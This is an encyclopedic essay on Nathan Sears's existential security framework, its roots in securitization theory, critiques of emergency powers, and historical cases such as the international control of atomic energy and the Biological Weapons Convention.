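# Nathan Alexander Sears's Existential Security Framework and Its Use in AI Governance Research

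## The Existential Security framework and the ideas behind it

Existential security is a framework for security policy that aims to protect humankind, rather than a state or an individual. Nathan Alexander Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, proposed it in *Existential Security* (2020), an article in the journal *Global Policy*. He grouped nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) together as human-made dangers that could end civilization or the species. Sears had been a policy fellow in the Canadian government and defended his doctorate at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles's (2023) introduction to the journal's memorial forum. He died in March 2023.

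Any security policy rests on assumptions, stated or not, about what must survive, what threatens it, who protects it, and with what tools. Security scholars call the thing that must survive the *referent object*. For most of modern history governments took it to be the state, so rival armies were the threat, the government was the protector, and soldiers, weapons and alliances were the tools. The Danish theorist Ole Wæver wrote in 1995 that "the concept of security refers to the state". Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* uses that line as the epigraph to an argument for protecting humanity instead.

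### Securitization and macrosecuritization

In the 1990s many scholars wanted to widen the concept of security to cover the environment, poverty or gender equality. Wæver thought they had not considered what the language of security, with its "us" and "them", would do to those fields. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, stress this background because Sears borrowed his central tool, securitization theory, from Wæver's circle, known as the Copenhagen School. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

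In securitization theory, somebody with standing, usually a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something that an audience values. The speaker claims that ordinary procedure cannot cope and that the danger justifies extraordinary measures. If the audience accepts this, the issue leaves normal politics, and the government can do things it otherwise could not, such as suspending rights or spending without the usual scrutiny. Wæver therefore calls "securityness" "a quality, not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). A virus can be a medical problem one month and a security emergency the next without any change in the virus. Researchers study who securitizes, which issues, on behalf of what, and under what conditions the attempt succeeds, a list that the call for papers *Securitization and International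 Security during the COVID-19 Pandemic* repeats from the 1998 book.

The founders of securitization theory were wary of securitization and preferred, in the long run, to return issues to ordinary bargaining. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, recalls a debate over the same worry when Sears presented his framework online to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in May 2020. Securitizing a danger may be necessary to get states to cooperate against it, but it may also give cover to illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

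Most of the Copenhagen School's cases concern states or nations, which the school places at the middle level of world politics. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall the school's two reasons for this focus: such groups easily cast one another as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of individuals or of the whole world. They added the term *macrosecuritization* for securitizations above the middle level, which can organize or absorb many smaller ones. Their cases include the war on terror and, as the standard example, the Cold War. Each side in the Cold War described a threat to its whole way of life, and local conflicts on several continents took their meaning from that larger conflict.

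Neither of those had humanity as its referent object, so a macrosecuritization can be very large and still set one part of the world against another. Buzan and Wæver mention attempts to make all humankind the referent, around nuclear annihilation and later the environment. They conclude, in a passage Lewis-Jones quotes, that "the system-level has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale". Sears later examined this poor record in his dissertation, calling it macrosecuritization failure.

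### The argument of the 2020 article

Sears starts by defining an *anthropogenic existential threat* as a danger that originates in human agency and could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. The requirement of human origin excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes. It also makes the danger political, since people might restrain what they have built. The severity requirement excludes nearly every war, famine and epidemic on record.

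The threats form a spectrum, which in Belfield's summary runs from nuclear and biological weapons through environmental risks such as climate change to emerging technologies such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In 2020, general AI was still a projection, whereas nuclear weapons had existed for 75 years and their effects were a matter of physics. Sears classed them together because of the worst that each could do. The outline of his 2021 course, *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics*, gives some idea of what he feared from AI. It pairs AI with climate change as the cases for a final class on the "age of existential threats" and lists "technological loss-of-control" among that class's key concepts. In a separate paper, he used nuclear war, climate change and AI to assess which states had the power to destroy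 humanity, and concluded that the United States, Russia and China did.

Sears then treats these threats as a matter of security. Security means protecting some referent object from threats to its survival. Humankind can be such an object, and some dangers now threaten its survival, so protecting it from them is security in the usual sense of the word. Sears writes, in a sentence that Hobson and Corry quote, that the logic is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content".

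This is hard to fault as a point about definitions, but it is weaker as advice. Even if the word fits, governments may not treat human survival as urgently as they would an invasion, or act well if they do. Hobson and Corry find Sears optimistic on both counts, and they doubt that a logic drawn from the habits of twentieth-century states can be applied at a planetary scale without changes.

Sears's argument also contains a tension. For the Copenhagen School, a threat becomes a security matter through what people say and accept. Sears adopts this pattern of speech and response, but the dangers he has in mind, such as nuclear war, exist whether or not anyone speaks of them or accepts that they are threats. The political theorist Rita Floyd offers a way to resolve this, holding that securitization can be morally justified only where the threat is real. Lewis-Jones adopts her test in applying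 existential security to nuclear weapons. It seems to suit Sears's purposes better than the original theory, because he wants to recommend a securitization, while the Copenhagen School mostly wants to explain how securitizations happen.

Sears finds serious limitations in two existing frameworks for security policy. One of them, *human security*, takes individual people as its referent object. Harries and Rodríguez, in *Human Security*, date its formal announcement to the United Nations Development Programme's 1994 report. It extended the concept of security beyond the state, and Sears builds on that change. Its weakness on existential threats is largely one of scale and priority. A policy focused on the dangers of daily life will put hunger, disease, crime and repression, which do harm every year, ahead of a catastrophe that has never happened, even one that would kill everyone. Extinction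 would also prevent all future generations from existing, and a framework built around existing individuals has no obvious place for them.

Sears objects more strongly to *national security*, arguing that applying it could make existential threats worse. A government using this frame judges a danger by how it affects the state's position against its rivals, so a weapon that endangers everyone but gives its owner an edge looks like protection. Rivals reason the same way, and each weapon acquired for safety adds to the danger they share. Nuclear arsenals are the clearest example. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, observes that in the thermonuclear age "survival has become premised on the threat of total annihilation". Existential security includes parts of human security, according to Lewis-Jones's reading of the 2020 article, but remains at odds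 with most national security policy.

Sears replaces them with a frame in which humankind is the referent object and the threats are anthropogenic and existential. The frame takes from securitization theory the idea that a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures. Later writers have said more about what those measures might be. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* that for nuclear weapons they probably include abolition and "common security", in which rivals seek safety with each other instead of against each other.

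| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Core value | The state's survival and independence | Each person's safety and basic welfare | The survival of civilization and the species |
| Threats | Rival states and their armed forces | Hunger, disease, violence, repression | Human-made dangers that could bring collapse or extinction |
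| Means | Military force, deterrence, the balance of power | Development, public health, protection of rights | Exceptional measures; for Lewis-Jones, nuclear abolition and common security |
| Actors | Each state for itself, or with allies | Governments, international bodies, aid organizations | For Belfield, the great powers in agreement |
| Time horizon | The present rivalry and the next one | The lives of people now living | For Lewis-Jones, humanity's long-term future |

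Even supporters of the new frame have not settled how far it displaces national security. Belfield takes from Sears the lesson that "national survival requires humanity's survival", so the two coincide once a government understands its position. Lewis-Jones argues that only states can carry out the policy, and that they will do so only if they come to see it as serving their own national security. That may well be right, but it would mean that the new frame still depends on appeals to national security to succeed.

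### Ord's different use of the term

The philosopher Toby Ord also used the term "existential security" in 2020, in his book *The Precipice*, but he meant a state of the world in which existential risk is negligible and stays so. Humanity would reach this state by getting through the most pressing risks and then nearly eliminating future ones. It would then reflect on what to do with the future, and finally realize its potential. Sears uses the term for a way of making policy, which a government could adopt generations before humanity reached the state Ord describes.

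Ord and Sears also define catastrophe differently. Ord is concerned with the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so his definition covers both an asteroid and a worldwide tyranny that kept everyone alive but could never fall. Sears's definition covers neither, but it does include a collapse of civilization from which people recovered after some centuries, which Ord's excludes.

Later usage has blurred the distinction between existential security as a framework and as a condition. Lewis-Jones works from Sears's framework but also describes existential security as a "state of 'high security'" to attain. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply to Joseph Nye's ethics of deterrence, calls for a new paradigm for "providing existential security", which also sounds like a condition. Readers of work on AI or nuclear policy therefore have to check which sense the author intends.

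### Forces of destruction and modes of protection

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), published in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, Sears explains why national security would fail now after serving many states tolerably well for a long time. His argument rests on historical security materialism, a theory from the American political scientist Daniel Deudney.

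Deudney built the theory, in *Geopolitics as theory* (2000), by adapting Marx's account of production. Marx held that a society's tools and techniques of production determine which institutions can last, and that the two come into contradiction when the tools outgrow the institutions. Deudney replaced production with destruction. The *forces of destruction* are the destruction that geography and technology together make possible. *Modes of protection* are ways of organizing for safety, and Deudney distinguished a realist mode, centered on the state, from a federal-republican one. Whether a mode of protection works depends on the forces of destruction it faces. A city wall, for example, kept a town safe only until cannon could breach it.

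Sears applied the scheme to the present and added higher levels to it. In his account, the forces of destruction now include all anthropogenic existential threats. The inherited modes of protection against them are war, the use of military force and the balance of power. The next level consists of the political units and their structure, which are nation-states in anarchy, meaning that no authority exists above them. The top level consists of security ideologies, which are the primacy of national security and the doctrines of self-help and power politics. Sears argued that these other levels no longer match the forces of destruction. No state could survive alone a danger that would destroy humanity, so states now depend on one another for survival, and a policy that secures one nation at the others' expense no longer secures even that nation.

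Nuclear weapons, which abruptly changed the forces of destruction, show how the parts of the framework fit together. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) recounts that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, with an explosive power of several tonnes of TNT for every person alive. The two countries could deliver them almost at once. The older mode of protection relied on keeping an enemy's forces away from the population, or defeating them before they did too much harm. A state can do neither with confidence against so many long-range nuclear missiles. Countries outside the conflict cannot count on distance to protect them either, because a large exchange could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and temperatures and harvests collapse.

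States responded with deterrence, the idea that nobody will launch a nuclear attack if doing so would be suicidal. Protection then depends on the enemy's judgment and on the absence of accidents on both sides. The whole argument depends on whether this protection is workable, and Deudney sorts the answers into three schools. Repairers see nuclear weapons as one more innovation that states can handle with better strategy and weapons. Reformers want deterrence, stabilized by arms control, and would leave the system of states as it is. Revolutionists think that such a large change in the means of destruction demands an equally large change in world order, though they disagree about world government, which some fear would end in despotism. Sears, who called the new situation a material "revolution", clearly belongs with the last group.

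The reformers have a serious case. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and the great powers have not fought one another directly on anything like the scale of the world wars. Without giving up sovereignty, states also banned many kinds of nuclear test, kept the weapons out of Antarctica and off the seabed, and cut their arsenals deeply at the end of the Cold War. Sears taught this side of the debate too. For the class on nuclear weapons in his 2021 course, he assigned Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, two leading theorists of deterrence, and asked whether the weapons were "a source of international peace and security".

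Eighty years is a short trial, however, for a system that must never fail. The true annual risk of deterrence breaking down is unknown, but if it were 1 percent, the odds of getting through a century would be about 37 percent. Lewis-Jones cites a war game of a conflict over Taiwan, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Those rounds began with the war already under way, so they help show how a war might escalate, but not how likely one is. Deudney adds that the arms control record has been deteriorating since about 2000, which he blames on states' failure to maintain it. That weakens the reformers' evidence but doesn't quite make the revolutionists' case, because states could in principle restore the treaties they have let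 lapse.

Even if Sears is right that the old modes of protection have stopped working, the theory does not imply that states will give them up. Nation-states and national security doctrine have coexisted with nuclear weapons since 1945. The materialist argument addresses what would keep people safe, but a separate explanation is needed for why governments keep doing something else.

The 2020 framework takes its form, with a valued object, an existential threat and exceptional measures, from securitization theory, as Hobson and Corry show. Thinking about nuclear weapons, which reached Sears largely through Deudney, supplied the claim that technology has changed what survival requires. Lewis-Jones does trace existential security back to nuclear thinkers. He names Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Morgenthau, along with a group of writers, including Günther Anders and John Herz, whose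 thought van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics*, call "nuclear realism" and date from about 1952 to 1963. Sears knew some of this literature and recommended Herz and Morgenthau to his students, but it was Lewis-Jones who traced the lineage. Climate change was also on Sears's list from the start, and it involves no arsenal to dismantle or adversary to deter. Calling the framework an adaptation of nuclear security would therefore misdescribe it, though the nuclear example can give that impression.

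## Objections to making humanity the object of security

Sears's framework met objections almost as soon as he presented it. He had planned to visit the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in March 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented the trip, and he gave the paper online that May. According to Belfield, a researcher at the centre, the debate about securitization that followed led to a draft paper disagreeing with Sears. The subject had practical relevance that spring, when governments were closing borders and confining people to their homes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a critique of existential risk studies, notes that governments used emergency powers more in 2020 than ever before. The field it critiques studies human extinction and the collapse of civilization.

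The fullest published criticism came three years later, in the forum that *Global Policy* devoted to Sears after his death. The forum's editors, Lecavalier and Stiles, thought that scholars best honor a colleague by arguing with his ideas. Some of the pieces are personal, but two concern the problems of existential security itself. Steven Bernstein (2023), in *Existential security and the governance challenge*, addresses the contradictions ("antinomies" in the subtitle) of securitization. The other article is by Tom Hobson, of the same Cambridge centre, and Olaf Corry, of the University of Leeds.

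The discussion has stayed small. Lecavalier and Stiles describe the 2020 article as the most highly cited publication of *Global Policy: Next Generation*, the journal's initiative for early-career researchers. EconPapers, a bibliographic site that mainly covers economics, listed nine citations in March 2025. The full count must be higher, since the site misses much of the international relations literature, but even several times that number would be modest for a proposal to reorganize security policy around humanity.

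### Who counts as humanity

Hobson and Corry credit Sears as one of the first to think systematically about what security means for existential risks. They object first to his choice of humanity as the thing to protect. They argue that describing one humanity facing one danger hides how much more some people are exposed to extreme risks than others, and how much more some do to produce them. For instance, a family farming a river delta may lose its land early to climate change despite having emitted almost no greenhouse gases.

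Europeans who spoke for humanity or civilization often placed other peoples outside it, as "savages" who belonged to nature, and committed violence in its name. Hobson and Corry conclude that anyone who names humanity as the thing to be secured helps to decide who belongs to it and what its interests are, rather than only describing a group that already exists. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty has hoped for a shared human consciousness that would come before politics. Hobson and Corry think this might be desirable, but they doubt that anyone can speak from such a position, because everyone who claims to speak for humanity does so from within a particular community, and some communities have more power than others.

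A simple reply is that extinction would kill everyone, however the boundaries of humanity are drawn, so no one needs a theory of the human to see a common interest in avoiding it. This reply is much weaker for the collapse of civilization, which Sears's definition also covers. Lewis-Jones, who defends the framework, takes humanity to be "a single group worthy of collective survival" and writes that existential security "dismisses the value of human futures in which 'advanced civilisation' has collapsed". People who now live with few of the benefits of advanced civilization might be less willing to dismiss those futures.

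Sears could also answer part of the objection about inequality. His paper on which states have the power to destroy humanity discusses the "differential responsibility of the great powers", according to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A Sears 1987-2023*, an obituary on the Effective Altruism Forum. A policy can protect everyone and still hold three governments chiefly responsible for the danger. This answer doesn't settle who decides what protection requires or who pays for it.

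By then Sears had doubts of his own. In September 2020, four months after the Cambridge talk, he wrote to Belfield about an article by Mitchell and Chaudhury on white visions of apocalypse. He said his bibliographies consisted of "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He also worried that a field so concerned with the far future could overlook the present, including indigenous societies' practices for surviving genocide and disappearance. He admitted that "my own work is guilty of papering-over difference" and asked who defines humanity and for what ends.

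This concedes much of what Hobson and Corry argued in 2023. Sears's remedy was a "truly global discussion", in which different communities might put different threats first and imagine different responses. It is hard to see how his framework could accommodate that, because it puts collapse and extinction first from the outset, and a real discussion would have to be free to reach another answer. In the abstract of his 2022 dissertation, Sears still refers to humankind in the singular. He also observes that no world political body has the authority to "speak" security for humanity, so the great powers collectively determine the outcome. This may well describe world politics correctly, but it confirms Hobson and Corry's suspicion about who would speak for humanity.

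### Risks and threats

Hobson and Corry think Sears paid too little attention to the difference between threats, which are the subject of securitization theory, and risks, which researchers on human extinction mostly write about. A threat looms and would cause harm directly, like an army massing on a border. A risk is a condition that makes some future harm possible, such as the spread of cheap equipment for altering viruses. A government can end the emergency by defeating the army or making peace with it. But it can never reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic to zero, so if it responds to risks as it would to threats, it has no obvious point at which to stop. Hobson and Corry call this a politics of "total risk-security". They accept that it might improve preparation for distant dangers, but they fear it would lead to deeper and wider securitization than anyone originally wanted.

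Their example is a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that anybody could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become much better at policing their own populations or at solving global problems together. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

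Bostrom writes that general protection against "black ball" technologies that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would need "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Cremer and Kemp describe a version in which every citizen would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and state employees would monitor the feeds and send drones or police to stop a suspect.

Critics often leave out how conditional Bostrom's case for surveillance is. He calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question and says his argument does not settle whether such surveillance is desirable. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom makes the strength of the case depend on how probable the hypothesis is. Bostrom also lists milder measures for narrower dangers, such as background checks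 in some biological laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

These corrections are fair, but the objection remains. Bostrom adds that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be running before anyone invented the technology. A government that took this seriously would have to act before it knew whether the condition held. Sears's definition sets a higher bar for severity than Bostrom's but no minimum likelihood, so a very improbable danger still qualifies.

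Other scholars see the language of risk as the safer of the two. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 25 American texts about AI from government, technical organizations and the press. They found that some government bodies described AI as a threat involving an adversary and requiring exceptional measures, while others described it as a risk requiring precaution and regulation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, about 11 percent of the labels the researchers gave to passages concerned militarization and 3 percent concerned regulation. For President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were about 2 percent and 20 percent. The comparison is weak evidence of which approach prevails in Washington, since a commission on national security would write more about the military, but it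 does show that a government can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor managing AI as a risk and, in time, returning it to ordinary politics. They concede that talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and lead people to police themselves. Hobson and Corry have a similar worry, and the two pairs disagree less than they first appear to. Hobson and Corry fear a combination of dangers that never end and governments that respond with powers designed for war. Sears's framework encourages that combination because it pairs dangers that may be decades away with the exceptional measures of securitization theory.

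Sears could have avoided the objection by asking only for ordinary regulation, but that would have left little of the securitization theory. Whether that would be a loss depends on what ordinary politics can achieve. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's order made developers of the largest AI models report on their training and test results, much as drug and aircraft makers must report to regulators. They think AI would probably have to be securitized before governments could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability.

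### Who declares the emergency

Sears held that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry reply that this logic is the product of a particular history. Wæver built securitization theory as a simplified model of how the concept of security worked when he was writing. That usage went back to about 1940, when "national security" institutions began to replace ministries of war, especially in the United States. The theory therefore assumes a sovereign state that can declare an emergency, and no such authority exists for the planet.

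Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Laws are written for normal times, so someone must judge when times are no longer normal and what officials may then do. In his view, whoever makes that judgment holds the real power, regardless of the constitution. If governments adopted existential security, the actor who could declare humanity in danger would also get to define humanity and choose the means of saving it. Hobson and Corry expect a "global security elite" to take that role within the existing hierarchy of states and to pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

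Cremer and Kemp give evidence of how governments use such powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's present surveillance network. The danger of sudden nuclear war had earlier been used to justify a new degree of military secrecy and giving the president alone the ability to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for this tendency of governments to reassert their authority in a crisis. They also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where executives used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and governments that use emergency powers more may be worse at disaster relief for other reasons.

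Most of these examples count against national security, which Sears also opposed. American officials built the nuclear secrecy system to protect their own country from a rival. Governments have rarely treated the survival of all humanity as an emergency, so there is little record of how they would behave if they did. Hobson and Corry would point to the discouraging record of wars and interventions that liberal states have justified as protecting human life.

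Sears's best answer is the kind of measure he proposed. In the 2020 article, according to the summary in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, he names "mutual restraint and resilience" as the way to protect humanity and assigns the task to states and global political institutions. Such restraint applies to whoever holds the dangerous capability. If Russia and the United States cut their arsenals and admit each other's inspectors, the exceptional measure binds both governments and gives neither new power over its citizens. This answers much of the Schmittian objection in the case of nuclear weapons.

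Restraint by states works less well where the danger could come from thousands of laboratories or a few individuals, because it would require states to monitor people. AI may raise the same difficulty. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* (2025) cites a 2024 report that proposed monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models. The report warned that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Restraint can also preserve a hierarchy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country gave up the right to nuclear weapons, while five kept theirs in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament.

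Floyd's requirement that the threat be real is part of her Just Securitization Theory, which sets further conditions on emergency measures. *When is securitization morally required*, a chapter on the theory, allows securitization only when it promises to be the best option for dealing with a just cause, and makes it a duty for governments only after plausible and less harmful alternatives have failed. These tests would exclude much of what Cremer and Kemp fear, but somebody has to apply them, which raises Schmitt's question again. The condition for a duty also suits extinction threats poorly, because a government that waits for the alternatives to fail may then be unable to act.

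Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on policies for reducing existential risk, and a wider public to approve them, because voters are unlikely to accept drastic sacrifices for speculative gains. New Humanist calls for laws that are transparent, proportionate and open to challenge, and criticises the lack of firm expiry dates in the European Union's AI Act.

The Patriot Act is a discouraging precedent for both proposals. An elected Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1, and Congress attached expiry dates to many of its surveillance powers but later made most of them permanent. There is also no assembly of citizens for the whole world, so the democratic remedy is still an aspiration at that scale.

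All these safeguards are meant to restrain governments that are too quick to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf. Sears's dissertation starts from the opposite problem, "the recurrent failure of states to take extraordinary action" for human survival. If he was right, the security elite that Hobson and Corry describe is for now more likely to keep claiming emergency powers for the nation than to claim them for humanity.

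## Why states fail to protect humanity as a whole

Scholars of securitization have generally neglected failed attempts, as Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) complain in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. Sears made them the subject of his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He defines a macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states then do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. The definition excludes warnings from people without such a claim, and dangers that nobody raised. Applying it requires judging how much action would have been enough, which matters a good deal for one of Sears's cases.

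### Two narratives and three variables

Sears thought that warnings about a danger to humanity usually lose to warnings that present the same danger as a threat to the nation. *Humanity securitization* treats the danger itself as the enemy and seeks to protect everyone through mutual restraint, including some limits on sovereignty. *National securitization* treats a rival state as the enemy and seeks to protect the nation by staying ahead. In 1945, for example, a physicist could warn that atomic bombs threatened mankind, while a general could warn that a Soviet atomic bomb would threaten America. Both warnings were reasonable, but the physicist's led toward international control and the general's toward secrecy and more bombs.

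Since no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on the great powers. If humanity securitization prevails among them, they may reach a consensus and act on it. If national securitization prevails, they compete, and each puts its own power first. Sears named three variables that affect which narrative wins:

- the stability of the distribution of power between states, since a government that expects to be overtaken has more reason to fear its rivals
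- the power and interests of the domestic groups trying to persuade the government, such as scientists, soldiers and companies
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat

Macrosecuritization fails, in his summary, when these conditions make fear of "the Other" outweigh fear of the shared danger.

The theory requires a list of the states whose agreement counts, which Sears had drawn up in *Great Powers, Polarity, and Existential Threats to Humanity*. He proposed that only states capable of destroying humanity are great powers, and assessed that capability in eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) across nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States met the standard. Germany and Japan did not, although their economies were larger than Russia's in dollar terms. Sears concluded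 that the international system is multipolar and discussed whether the three might manage the threats together, as great powers have sometimes managed other problems of world order.

The line between these three and the rest is less firm than it looks in the list. Lewis-Jones cites research indicating that even a contained regional nuclear war could kill as many people as the Second World War and significantly change the climate. Britain, France or India may therefore be closer to Sears's lower threshold, the collapse of civilization, than he allowed. His standard also doesn't fit the earliest case in the dissertation, because no state would have counted as a great power in mid-1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs and it had about nine.

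### The ten episodes

Sears surveyed ten attempts to securitize a threat to humanity. Four were at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter. The other six were the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency, and biodiversity loss. He then closely studied atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 on.

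The survey shows that failure is common but not inevitable. However, its ten episodes are not independent, because four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and many of the same governments took part in all of them.

The successes in the list also required relatively little of the great powers, a pattern that Sears's three variables do not cover. The non-proliferation treaty mainly bound countries that had no nuclear weapons, and companies could replace the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer at modest cost. Success in the failed cases would have required governments to give up nuclear weapons or fossil fuels. Nuclear winter is harder to classify because no treaty dealt with it directly, though Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the research had influenced him. A skeptic could reasonably argue that states protect humanity when doing so requires little of them, whatever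 their leaders say.

### The control of atomic energy

People whom governments had reason to trust warned them early about the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about control before anyone had used the weapon. That September they rejected the idea and agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, start their history of the attempt at international control in 1944 and describe the problem as how to prevent destructive uses and an arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely.

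The attempt to put atomic energy under international control got surprisingly far. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to work on eliminating atomic weapons. In March, an American committee guided largely by Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan based on this proposal. Baruch added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

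Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of them American, and then agree on controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

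Sears's variables fit this case well. The distribution of power was very unstable because Germany and Japan had just collapsed and the United States had a huge advantage in its nuclear monopoly, which many scientists expected to last only a few years. Baruch's sequence would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States still had one, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their lead in exchange for a promise.

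In the United States, the scientists had prestige and public attention, but officials who wanted secrecy, such as General Leslie Groves, controlled the program. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed approaching Moscow directly in September 1945, days before he retired, but the cabinet was split over the proposal. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke the following February and helped the advocates of secrecy. Soviet scientists could not campaign publicly at all, and Stalin had put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of the bomb project.

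In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Matthew Rendall (2026) judges that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

The case fits the theory, but all three variables favored national securitization, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the failure. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, his beliefs alone would explain the failure, and the scientists' weakness in Washington would have made little difference.

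### The Biological Weapons Convention

States did agree to ban biological weapons, at least on paper. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with them separately from chemical weapons, which armies valued more. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. The Soviet Union, which had insisted on a single treaty for both kinds, dropped that demand in March 1971. A year later, governments began signing a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapon.

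By then the distribution of power was steadier than in 1946. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and the two governments were negotiating limits on them. The domestic balance had shifted too. American military chiefs wanted to keep some offensive capability, but the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, favored giving it up. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued against germ weapons to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, which made the subject politically awkward. Nixon's announcement in 1969 was close to pure humanity securitization. He warned of global epidemics and said that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

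Nixon was less lofty in private. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The ban also served the national interest, because biological weapons were potentially cheap and a country with a large nuclear arsenal had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to make them. Both narratives therefore supported the same policy, so the case does not show that the humanity narrative would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

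A Hoover Institution (2025) paper on biosecurity partly credits cultural and political norms with halting the development and use of these weapons. This explanation is closer to what Sears's argument requires, because a norm can restrain a government that would gain from breaking it. However, the Soviet government broke this norm almost immediately.

### Belfield's two challenges

Belfield wrote that he would have pushed Sears on whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, went on to run the largest biological weapons program in history, which Belfield describes as the only one ever to approach nuclear weapons in destructive capacity. The Soviet government greatly expanded the program in the early 1970s, as it was joining the convention, and employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979, an accidental release of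 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, who helped run the program and left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

Other governments had few means of finding out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, examines the powers each agreement gives the international body that monitors and enforces it. The convention created no such body. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

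Whether the convention was a success depends on which part of Sears's theory one applies. Two of the great powers did agree to it, although China joined only in 1984. But Sears defines failure by whether states respond sufficiently to the danger, and the treaty does not look sufficient, since the Soviet Union built its largest germ arsenal while bound by it. If the convention counts as a failure, all three of the episodes Sears studied closely are failures, and he has no success to compare them with. The fairest coding is probably a partial success, because the United States destroyed its stockpile and the ban has outlived the Soviet program, but that is still a weaker contrast with 1946 than his argument needs.

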